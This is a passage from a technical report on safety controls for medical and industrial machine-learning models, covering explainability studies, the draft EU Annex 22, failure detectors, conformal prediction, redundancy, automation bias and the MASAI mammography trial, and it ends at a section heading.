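The heat maps for the biased models could highlight areas unrelated to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a chance to become suspicious. But showing the heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost. The plausible range for this improvement ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, which allows for a modest benefit but not a full recovery. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that models can be systematically biased, and clinicians with better training might do better. The online cases also lacked much of what a physician learns at the bedside.

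*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) suggests one reason why explanations may not help users detect failures. In the study, intensive-care physicians prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs for six simulated patients with sepsis, some of whom had unsafe recommendations from an AI system. The physicians looked at unsafe recommendations for longer than at safe ones, but did not spend appreciably more time on the accompanying explanations.

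Newer evidence has not overturned these results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 literature review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. These averages cover all the scans, so heat maps could still have helped on the few where the model was wrong.

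The most favourable of these studies compared three kinds of explanation among 118 people. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, did best for understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not experts, and greater trust helps only when the model is right. For risk assessment, the useful measure is the share of wrong outputs that people reject with and without the explanation.

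### Rudin, London and the Bern group

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) concludes that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones, at least where the stakes are high. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which ones.

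An interpretable model might be a short list of rules or a scoring system whose points a physician can add up by hand. Rudin disputes the common belief that such models are less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. MHRA's workshop report calls this belief a myth. The argument is harder to apply to images, because a single pixel means nothing. Some interpretable image models show similar parts of training images as the reason for an output, but a person still has to judge whether the similarity is medically relevant.

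In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher London argues that regulators should ask for good evidence that a model is accurate in a clearly defined use, and that demanding explanations is misguided if it leads hospitals to choose a less accurate model. London points out that physicians prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, and that lithium is still only partly understood. Some treatments with convincing explanations, on the other hand, have turned out to be useless or harmful in trials.

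The pneumonia study supports London in one respect, because a test in another hospital system revealed a weakness that the internal test had missed. But the comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. A drug that works in New York will probably work in Indiana, because the patients' bodies are much alike. The pneumonia model's internal score depended partly on which hospital had taken the image, so there was no similar reason to expect the same performance elsewhere. A manufacturer that can't test a model at every hospital needs another reason to expect the same performance, and understanding the model would provide one.

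London addresses the probability of failure, while Rudin addresses detectability. Accuracy tests estimate how often a model fails, but they don't help a radiologist recognise that it has failed on the scan they are reading, whereas an interpretable model's reasoning might.

Mercolli and colleagues treat interpretability as optional in their hospital example. They argue that a clinic can use any model safely if it adapts the workflow to the risk, and that the degree of interpretability is partly subjective. BS/AAMI 34971, which provides guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, is similarly flexible. According to MHRA, manufacturers of opaque systems should provide a justification and suitable mitigations under this guidance.

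Mercolli and colleagues credit interpretability with lowering the risk scores for occurrence and severity, but not for detectability. A lower occurrence score makes sense only if developers use what they learn to change the model. Understanding a model doesn't by itself make it fail less often, but retraining it without a misleading cue that developers have discovered may.

It is harder to justify the claim that interpretability affects severity. An undetected tumour does the same damage whether or not anyone can explain why the model missed it. Interpretability could lead a clinic to restrict the model to less dangerous uses, but then the restriction itself would lower the severity.

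If a model and its use stay the same, interpretability can directly change only detectability. A physician who sees that an output depends on a marker in the corner of an image can reject that output. Mercolli and colleagues lower the detectability score on the basis of physicians' review rather than interpretability. However, such a review is more effective if reviewers can check the reasons for an output, so the two should be considered together. Mercolli and colleagues also acknowledge that current explanations may fail to support decisions and that small, deliberate changes to an image can distort these explanations.

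When the clinicians used the biased models, about 38% of their assessments were wrong without heat maps and 36% with them. These figures are only a rough guide to the share of model failures that went unnoticed, because some of the errors would have occurred without any model. But on the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, any share above 20% gets the worst detectability score, so the heat maps would not have changed the score.

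### Reading individual neurons

Other researchers try to understand the model's internal calculation instead of explaining single outputs. A neural network consists of many units, called neurons, that each compute a number from the numbers they receive. Researchers long believed that most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, and that examining them one at a time would therefore reveal little.

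Two publications from late 2026 challenge the view that individual neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one openly available language model have one main job, if positive and negative values are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* likewise found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

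The explanations that Adebayo and colleagues tested worked best when somebody already suspected a particular cue. If reviewers could find a neuron in a pneumonia model that responds to corner markers, they could discover a cue that nobody had suspected. They would still have to show that the neuron affects the diagnosis, for example by switching it off and counting how many outputs change. A cue could also be spread over many neurons, each of which looks harmless.

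Both findings concern language models, and neither is evidence that this kind of reading catches failures in a medical device, a drug factory or a car. A manufacturer therefore can't yet use them to justify a better detectability score. It would first need an experiment that measures how many hidden defects reviewers find when they examine models.

### The EU's draft Annex 22

Drug regulators have proposed making explanations part of routine testing. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of inspectorates, published a draft annex on artificial intelligence to their rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers models used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An example would be a model that inspects vials and rejects cracked ones.

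PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies only to models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It states that other models, including generative AI and large language models, should not be used in critical applications. If they are used in less critical work, qualified staff must make sure their output is suitable.

For the permitted models, the draft requires manufacturers to record during testing which features contributed to each decision. It suggests using heat maps, or SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input feature influenced an output. Someone must review these features before the company approves the test results. The system must also log the model's confidence in each output where applicable, and the manufacturer should consider having it report "undecided" when confidence is very low.

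A feature review can catch a cue that an expert recognises as irrelevant, such as a label on the vial's tray. It would be less useful for the model that rated deviations. In test data from the sterile site, the word "sterile" would have appeared as an influential feature, and an expert would probably have approved it because contamination is a serious risk there. The rule failed only at the packaging site. Other parts of the draft address that problem more directly by requiring manufacturers to describe the full range of inputs, divide it into subgroups such as sites, and check regularly that the inputs in use still fall within it.

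The draft also lets manufacturers test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but they must then monitor that person's training and the consistency of their work, and may have to review every output. This is reasonable only if the person can recognise the model's errors. The quality staff in the deviation case approved every rating, and requiring them to look at each one would not have changed the result.

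Industry objected mainly to the limits on model types. ISPE (2025), the comments of an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, asks regulators to allow adaptive and generative models in critical applications when manufacturers can justify them. It also considers the division into critical and non-critical uses too crude, since risk is a matter of degree. ISPE suggests replacing the review of every output with automatic monitoring that sends unusual cases to an expert, which would save time but could miss silent failures.

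*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an opinion article, explains why the draft's controls would be hard to extend to language models. If a user asks a language model to explain an answer, the model generates more text, which may be plausible without describing how it calculated that answer. The probabilities it assigns to words also don't measure whether a statement is true. Drapeau warns that a convincing but false explanation can be worse than none, because it gives an inspector unjustified confidence. These are good reasons for caution about generative models, but they don't count against the draft's requirements for the simpler models it covers.

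Regulators are reconsidering the exclusion. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, notes that the consultation had suggested support for generative AI. EMA asked the invited experts how manufacturers should manage risk where deficiencies may be hard to detect but could seriously affect patients, and whether there are decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

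The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and in February EMA (2026) expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. According to Drapeau, the inspectors' work plan was to give the Commission a final text in the fourth quarter. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft. As of early December 2026, manufacturers therefore still have the July 2025 version to plan from. Its exclusion of generative models is the part most likely to change.

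## Automatic controls: input checks, abstention, monitors and redundancy

Explanations have so far done little to help people notice a model's errors, so manufacturers also use controls that don't require anyone to understand the model. The table lists the main kinds.

| Control | What goes in | What it computes | Usual response | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | The image and its accompanying data | Whether the image is of a permitted or familiar kind | Reject the input | Probability of failure |
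| Abstention | The model's confidence or a similar score | Whether the score passes a threshold | Withhold the output and ask a person | Detection probability |
| Activation monitor | Numbers from inside the model | Whether they resemble those behind earlier correct outputs | Withhold the output and ask a person | Detection probability |
| Rule-based monitor | The outputs, often over several seconds | Whether they break a stated rule | Stop, slow down or switch to a fallback | Detection probability |
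| Hard limit | The command the system is about to carry out | Whether it exceeds a maximum | Reduce the command to the maximum | Severity |
| Redundancy | The outputs of two or more models | Whether they agree | Take the majority's answer or raise an alarm | Probability of failure (vote) or detection probability (alarm) |

If an input check rejects a scan on which the model would have been wrong, the team can count this as a prevented failure or a detected failure, but not both.

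### Input checks

The simplest input checks compare a scan's accompanying data with the conditions for which developers tested the model. For example, a program can block a knee scan from reaching a lung-tumour model, or a child's scan from reaching a model trained on adults. Engineers can test these checks like any other written code. The checks fail when the accompanying data are wrong, and they can't catch a problem for which nobody wrote a check. The EU's draft Annex 22 requires drug manufacturers to make a similar comparison regularly.

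Detectors of unfamiliar inputs do not need such a list. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary images. It usually reconstructs unusual images badly, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction can trigger an alarm.

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tried a similar detector in a test car in a German car park. A person lay on the ground in front of the car, a posture missing from the training data. The detector raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. After the researchers added the recorded scene to the training data, the model recognised the person and the detector raised no alarm. They tested only this scene, so the result gives no detection rate.

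### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Suppose a model processes 10,000 scans and fails on 100. A new scanner produced 500 of the scans, and the model fails on 20 of those. The other 80 failures occur on scans that look just like the training data. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scans would flag all 500 from the new scanner. It would catch only 20 of the 100 failures, and 480 of its 500 alarms would be on scans the model got right.

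Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested networks that outline organs and diseased tissue. The networks outlined some images from unfamiliar sources well and failed on several images from familiar sources, especially in the kidney-tumour and Covid collections.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* that a monitor can detect changes inside a model that don't affect its outputs. Their chest X-ray models turn each image into 1,024 internal numbers, which a final step converts into outputs. Some changes to the internal numbers cancel out in this step. The researchers made six such changes, which left every output the same. An alarm that monitored the internal numbers went off all six times, while one that monitored the outputs never did.

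They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as adding noise or blur. The internal alarm went off in 97% of these tests and the output alarm in 52%, but neither figure is a detection rate for errors. Changes in the average output best predicted how much less accurate the model's probabilities would become. A signal from the internal numbers best predicted how much worse the model would become at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, so the choice of alarm depends on which kind of deterioration matters. Each alarm compared two groups of 200 images, so it can warn a hospital about a new scanner but can't identify which patient's result is wrong.

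Methods designed to detect unfamiliar images can be very poor at detecting a classifier's errors. Shin and Kim tested one that measures how far an image is from the typical training images of each class. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.42 on one classifier, which is worse than guessing, and 0.81 on another. Softmax confidence reached 0.85 on both. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* likewise found that methods that detected unfamiliar inputs well did not reliably detect errors on familiar ones.

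### Abstention when confidence is low

With abstention, the system withholds an output when the model's confidence is below a threshold, and a physician reads the scan without that output. This raises the detection probability but gives the physician more work. Abstention does not catch errors the model makes with confidence above the threshold.

Researchers have proposed many replacements for softmax confidence. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores on chest X-rays, skin lesions, lung nodules and microscope images of cells. None of the published alternatives reliably beat softmax, though averaging softmax over several runs, with parts of the network randomly switched off each time, did slightly better overall. Rankings also changed between clinics. One method was the best on skin images from a New York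 cancer centre but did worse than others on images from a Barcelona hospital.

The main measure in this benchmark is the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all possible thresholds. With softmax, it was 0.5% for familiar skin lesions and 49% for types of lesion that were missing from the training data, so abstention offered hardly any protection for the missing types. For chest X-rays, the rate rose from 15% on familiar images to 23% on images from other sources.

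Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that softmax was the best score overall in general image classification. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, report that a 2026 medical benchmark found no score that did best in every setting. A manufacturer therefore can't choose a score from the literature and assume it will work at a new hospital.

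Abstention can also work less well when image quality drops. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested a model that outlines structures in images. Withholding the model's most uncertain pixels for review removed 46% of the errors on clean images, but only 8% after slight noise and blur and 25% after strong distortion. Under strong distortion, most pixels were wrong, and the uncertainty score could not separate the few correct ones efficiently. The paper recommends checking the score on a small labelled sample during use. If the score no longer ranks errors well, the system should flag whole images instead of pixels.

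Another approach is to run the network again on slightly altered copies of an image and see whether the answer changes. Kalita and Singh tried this with six alterations, including small rotations and blur. The resulting score detected errors on clean images less well than softmax, and with one group of networks it took 8 to 15 times as much computing. It did better than softmax on noisy images, because blurring removes some of the noise and can reverse an answer that the noise caused. However, this advantage almost disappeared when they combined the score with confidence and trained the combination only on other kinds of distortion.

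A wrong answer can also be stable. One network in the study recognised only 12% of retinal scans with drusen, which are deposits under the retina. Its wrong answers on these scans changed no more often than its other answers.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. Developers need n labelled cases that they have kept out of training, and they choose a tolerated error rate α, such as 5%. The method then has three steps:

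1. For each labelled case, compute a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus its confidence in the right answer.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number m as the threshold, where m is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new scan, include every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The guarantee requires the new scan and the labelled cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The score of the new scan's right answer is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. This score exceeds the threshold with probability at most α, so the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time. A hospital could accept the output when the set contains one answer and send the scan to a physician when the set contains both "tumour" and "no tumour" or is empty.

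The 95% guarantee is an average over all scans, so it can be met even if the method fails on all of the most important ones. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, prediction sets that are right for the 950 patients without a tumour and wrong for all 50 with one still meet the guarantee. Developers can set separate thresholds for scans with and without tumours, but they need enough labelled scans with tumours to do so.

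The guarantee also does not apply to the accepted outputs alone. Suppose the sets for 400 of 1,000 scans contain both answers, so they can't be wrong. All 50 permitted errors could fall among the other 600 scans. If the hospital accepted those 600 outputs, 8.3% of them would then be wrong, not 5%.

A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break exchangeability, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee holds for any number of labelled cases, but that its practical value depends heavily on that number. With α at 5% and fewer than 19 cases, m is larger than n, so every set has to contain every possible answer. With 99 cases, typically between 90% and 98% of the sets at a particular hospital will contain the right answer. With 999 cases, this range narrows to about 94% to 96%.

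Kalita and Singh use the same technique to guarantee instead that small alterations to an image will not change the model's answer. Their method needs no labels. At a tolerated error rate of 5%, it certified 23% of images, and the model was right on 98.9% of these, compared with 82.6% of the rest. But the certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong. The method also becomes nearly useless on distorted images. In a separate test, it certified at most 0.8% of them and at most 3.3% of clean images.

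### Monitors that read internal activations

A monitor can use a network's activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, even if nobody knows what they mean. Shin and Kim's CANARY method takes the activations just before the final step and removes the directions in which they vary most between training images, because softmax already reflects most of that information. It then measures the distance between what remains and the corresponding values for training images that the model correctly assigned to the same class. A large distance suggests that the image is unusual for that class. CANARY combines this distance with softmax confidence, using a single adjustable weight.

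Shin and Kim tested CANARY with five networks on 77 sets of distorted or unusual photographs, 385 conditions in all. On their main measure, CANARY matched or improved on softmax in 382 conditions and was negligibly worse in the other three. But the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on a network where softmax already worked well, and from 0.832 to 0.841 on one where it worked less well.

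Adding CANARY therefore has little downside for a manufacturer, but it may not catch many more failures. CANARY also can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class, as might happen when a tumour closely resembles healthy tissue. Shin and Kim leave medical images to future work.

The performance of some monitors depends heavily on the random starting values used in their training. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) treats the activations of successive layers as a signal and computes its frequencies and other statistics. A small second network learns to predict from these whether the classifier is wrong. Three training runs with different starting values gave AUROCs of 96%, 91% and 50%. The average of 79% combines two good monitors with one that is no better than guessing.

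The comparison with softmax in this study is also doubtful. Softmax had an AUROC of only 50.5%, whereas Kalita and Singh measured 92% on the same collection of small photographs with other networks. It is unclear whether the frequencies help. When Arunan J removed the main frequency analysis from one monitor, its AUROC rose from 91% to 96%, although the two versions had trained for different lengths of time. A manufacturer could train several monitors and keep the best one, but it would need new failures to test that monitor.

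### Rule-based monitors

A rule-based monitor checks outputs against a requirement that engineers have written. In Yang and Wang's FAME framework, a program turns such requirements into monitoring software. Their pedestrian rule required the detector to report anyone within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time. In one simulated drive, glare made the detector miss a pedestrian in 12 successive images, and the monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had disappeared from the detector's output.

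This works only if the detector has already found the pedestrian at least once, because otherwise the monitor has nothing to track. Yang and Wang also used the monitor's own rule to decide which drives counted as failures, so the 29 detections out of 31 mainly show that the monitor applies its rule correctly, not that the rule covers every dangerous error. Some of the failures were minor. In one, the detector's confidence dropped for three images while a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the pavement.

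The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, or about one drive in 28. If a false alarm triggers hard braking, that rate would itself be a hazard.

Yang and Wang suggest rules for other fields but have not tested them. For chest X-rays, they propose that any nodule larger than 5 mm must either receive a high confidence of cancer or go to a second system. To apply this rule to nodules the model misses, the monitor would need another way of finding them.

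### Fallback systems and hard limits

After an alarm, the system needs a safe response. Yang and Wang distinguish between stopping, switching to a backup and continuing with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed. The response needs its own hazard analysis because it can also cause harm. The Cruise taxi worsened a woman's injuries by pulling over when it should have stayed where it was.

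Aslam and colleagues describe a backup for automated cars that uses no machine learning. It groups points from a laser scanner, or lidar, into clusters and classifies rectangular ones as vehicles and cylindrical ones as pedestrians. Engineers can read and check these rules. But a person lying on the road, the case that set off the alarm in the car park, may not match the shape the rules use for pedestrians. The researchers have not yet tested the automatic switch to this backup.

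A hard limit reduces harm even if nobody detects the failure. Suppose a model wrongly sets an insulin pump to 20 units an hour, but the pump can deliver at most 2. The limit makes the worst possible injury less severe, although it doesn't change how often the model fails.

The limit on insulin has to apply to the total over several hours as well as to each hour, because repeated doses can add up to an overdose. It also has to suit the patient, because a limit that is safe for an adult may be dangerous for a small child, and a very low limit could withhold insulin from somebody who needs it.

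### Redundancy and correlated failures

A system can detect some errors by comparing the outputs of two models. Aslam and colleagues compared a camera model with a lidar model, but only for objects inside an area calculated from the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. When they put a box with a picture of a car on the road, the camera model detected a truck and the lidar model detected no vehicle, so the car stopped. A disagreement between two models shows that at least one is wrong but not which one, whereas a system with three models can use the majority's answer. Neither method helps if the models make the same mistake.

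Let p be the probability that each model fails, and ρ the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the models fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The probability that both fail on the same demand is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both fail if the failures are independent. The second is the covariance of the two failures, which is the additional probability of failing together. The table shows the results for two models that each fail on 1% of 20,000 scans.

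| Correlation | Both fail on | Joint failures | Share of the first model's failures on which the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% of scans | 2 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.06% | 12 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 61 | 69% |
| 1 | 1% | 200 | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.3, joint failures are about 31 times as common as they would be if the models failed independently. Comparing the two models' answers still reveals 69% of the first model's failures, provided that somebody resolves each disagreement correctly. Models that share mistakes also disagree less often, so a low rate of disagreement is not reassuring by itself. If each answer is either "tumour" or "no tumour", these two models disagree on 1.4% of scans, compared with 2% if their failures were independent.

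Engineers first encountered this problem with hand-written software. They hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, so that a majority vote would hide each program's mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 versions of a program, each written from the same specification. Each version went through one million tests, according to Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software. According to *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), the individual versions were extremely reliable, but more than one of them failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

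Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and people have started experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But if the same model writes every version, they may all contain the same misunderstanding of the specification.

Trained models can also fail together because their developers may have used the same public data, with labels from the same experts, or because the models may receive the same blurred scan. Using models from different companies does not remove all of these causes. In 2026, Tunctürk and colleagues took a majority vote among models from three companies, but they used only nine chemicals, too few to show how strongly the models' errors were correlated.

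Developers can measure the correlation by running both models on the same labelled scans and counting joint failures. In 10,000 scans, they should expect one joint failure if the models fail independently and about 31 if the correlation is 0.3. The bound from failure-free testing also applies to joint failures, so developers need about 30,000 scans with no joint failure to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

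### Detectors tested on a liver model's real failures

In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested failure detection on a model that was already outlining livers on CT scans at a cancer centre in Texas. Most studies test detectors on artificial distortions or public image collections. Three readers rated the model's outlines for 500 patients. By majority vote, 18 outlines were failures, meaning they needed major editing or were unusable.

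The model combines five networks, each trained on a different four-fifths of the same scans. The best detector compares their outlines in pairs and measures how much of each surface lies within 2 mm of the other. If the outlines differ too much, it raises an alarm. This adds little computation because the model already produces the five outlines.

The table compares this detector with three others. The external scans came from 69 sites in seven countries.

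| Detector | Internal failures caught | False alarms on good internal outlines | External failures caught | False alarms on good external outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 7 of 13 | 20% | 2 of 5 | 48% |
| Disagreement between the networks' probabilities | 10 of 13 | 37% | 5 of 5 | 46% |
| Disagreement between volumes | 11 of 13 | 23% | 5 of 5 | 24% |
| Disagreement between surfaces | 13 of 13 | 12% | 5 of 5 | 23% |

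These figures are actual detection probabilities, measured at thresholds that the researchers had fixed in advance on another 400 patients, but they come from only 18 failures. The paper gives the best detector a confidence interval of 100% to 100% because it resampled the same cases. The detector had caught every failure, so every resample also gave 100%. A detector with a true detection probability of 85% would have about a 5% chance of catching all 18, so the results only support a detection probability of at least about 85%.

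The false alarms also create work. On the internal scans, the best detector raised about 46 false alarms and 13 real ones, so only 22% of its alarms were real.

The five networks disagreed noticeably on every failure even though they shared most of their training data. This is encouraging for redundancy, but it may not hold for other tasks. If all five networks missed the same small tumour, they would agree perfectly. Bennett and colleagues recommend testing the method on tumours and other small structures.

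### How much credit to give a control

A risk assessment should credit a control only with the detection probability measured on the model's actual failures, at the threshold that will be used in operation. A detector that catches artificial noise or unfamiliar images may still miss those failures, because they can look quite different.

Even a good measurement covers only the causes of failure that occurred in the test. Other causes may defeat both the model and the control. For example, dirt on a camera can hide a pedestrian from the detector and from a monitor that uses the same images. Let b be the share of future failures that come from such untested common causes, and d the measured detection probability for all other failures. Then:

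share of failures undetected = b + (1 − b) × (1 − d)

If d is 85% and b is 5%, about 19% of failures go undetected. Raising d to 99% lowers this to 6%, but it can't fall below 5% unless the manufacturer removes a common cause, for example by giving the monitor its own sensor. A test that lacks the relevant causes can't measure b, so the team has to estimate it by listing what the model and the control share, such as sensors, training data and expert labels. The team needs a good reason to set b to zero.

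When several controls are combined, multiplying their miss rates can underestimate how many failures get past all of them. Suppose that, out of 100 failures, one control catches 80 and another catches 70. Multiplying the shares they miss (0.2 × 0.3) gives an estimate of 6 failures that get past both. But the second control may catch 68 of the 80 that the first one caught and only 2 of the other 20, in which case 18 get past both. The team should therefore measure the second control on the failures that the first one missed.

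Few controls will get a good detectability score under this rule. On the scale from the Bern example, a control that misses 19% of failures scores 9 out of 10. A score of 2 means that 0.2% go undetected, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 failures, all of them detected. To find that many failures at the liver model's failure rate of 3.6%, the hospital would have to label about 42,000 scans. Bennett and colleagues add that updating the model can make the threshold unsuitable, so developers may have to collect failures again.

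Hard limits are easier to credit because engineers can test them without waiting for the model to fail. They can send an insulin pump thousands of requests for excessive doses and check that it never delivers more than the maximum.

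## Human review, periodic testing and monitoring in use

Many risk assessments rely on a person to catch the model's errors. In the Bern example, the team assumed that physicians overlook about one faulty output in 500. Experiments suggest that clinicians overlook far more, although a well-designed workflow can still give good results overall.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. A radiologist makes an error of omission by skimming a scan because the model left it unmarked and so overlooking a tumour, and an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation. Both kinds of error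 lower the probability that human review detects the model's mistake.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

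| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Failures that went unnoticed at that rate would get the worst detectability score in the Bern example. The gap between the two columns is not due to wrong advice alone, because the columns cover different mammograms and correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first.

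Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They were offered recommendations from GPT-4o, and for half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. This half scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the other half. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, their scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Consulting the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of the participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

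These results are typical. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

### Errors that people and models share

A physician who agrees with a wrong output may have been influenced by it, or may have reached the same wrong answer without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) were able to separate these two explanations in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They saw an AI tool's suggestions in some consultations, and the tool ran unseen in the others.

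When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis agreed with it in about 56% of consultations where they could see it and 39% where they could not. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounted for perhaps 17 of the 56 percentage points, though the difference was not statistically significant. One of the researchers works for the tool's manufacturer.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, found even more overlap. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without a model's predictions, at least four weeks apart. In 120 of the 5,264 readings with the model, its prediction was wrong. The pathologists gave the right diagnosis in only 26 of these, a detection probability of 22%. In 93 they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model, but in 81 of those they were also wrong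 without it, so only 12 were changes from right to wrong.

Even if the model had misled nobody in those 12 readings, the pathologists would still have been wrong in 82 of the 120, or 68%. Measures against automation bias can't do much about such errors, because the cases are hard for people too. A hospital needs a different kind of check for these cases, such as a chemical stain or a more experienced specialist.

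The pathologists also rejected correct advice. With the model's help they were right in 91.7% of readings and wrong in about 437. The model was wrong in only 94 of those 437, so in roughly 340 the pathologists were wrong although the model was right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls this tendency, the opposite of automation bias, algorithmic aversion. A hospital that only warns its staff to distrust a model may reduce automation bias but cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevents.

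### The MASAI screening trial

A workflow can be safe even when reviewers miss most of the model's errors. In the lung study, the pathologists missed 78% of the model's errors, but the model was wrong so rarely that the missed errors made up only 1.8% of all readings. Accuracy was 8.5 points higher with the model than without it.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, provides stronger evidence because it followed real patients. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

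*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not find them, either before the next screening or within two years of the last.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
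| Sensitivity: share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is below the 20% increase that the researchers had set in advance as their limit, so they could conclude that the AI workflow was not appreciably worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

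The gain in sensitivity may overstate the reduction in harm. Based on the published rates, screening found about 260 cancers without AI and 340 with it, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Without AI, some of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms. Finding them raises sensitivity even if it prevents no harm.

The MASAI trial tested the whole workflow and did not measure how often radiologists noticed the software's errors. A manufacturer can cite it as evidence that a similar workflow works, but can't derive a detection probability from it. The result may not hold if a clinic keeps the software but changes who reads which mammograms.

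### What makes review more effective

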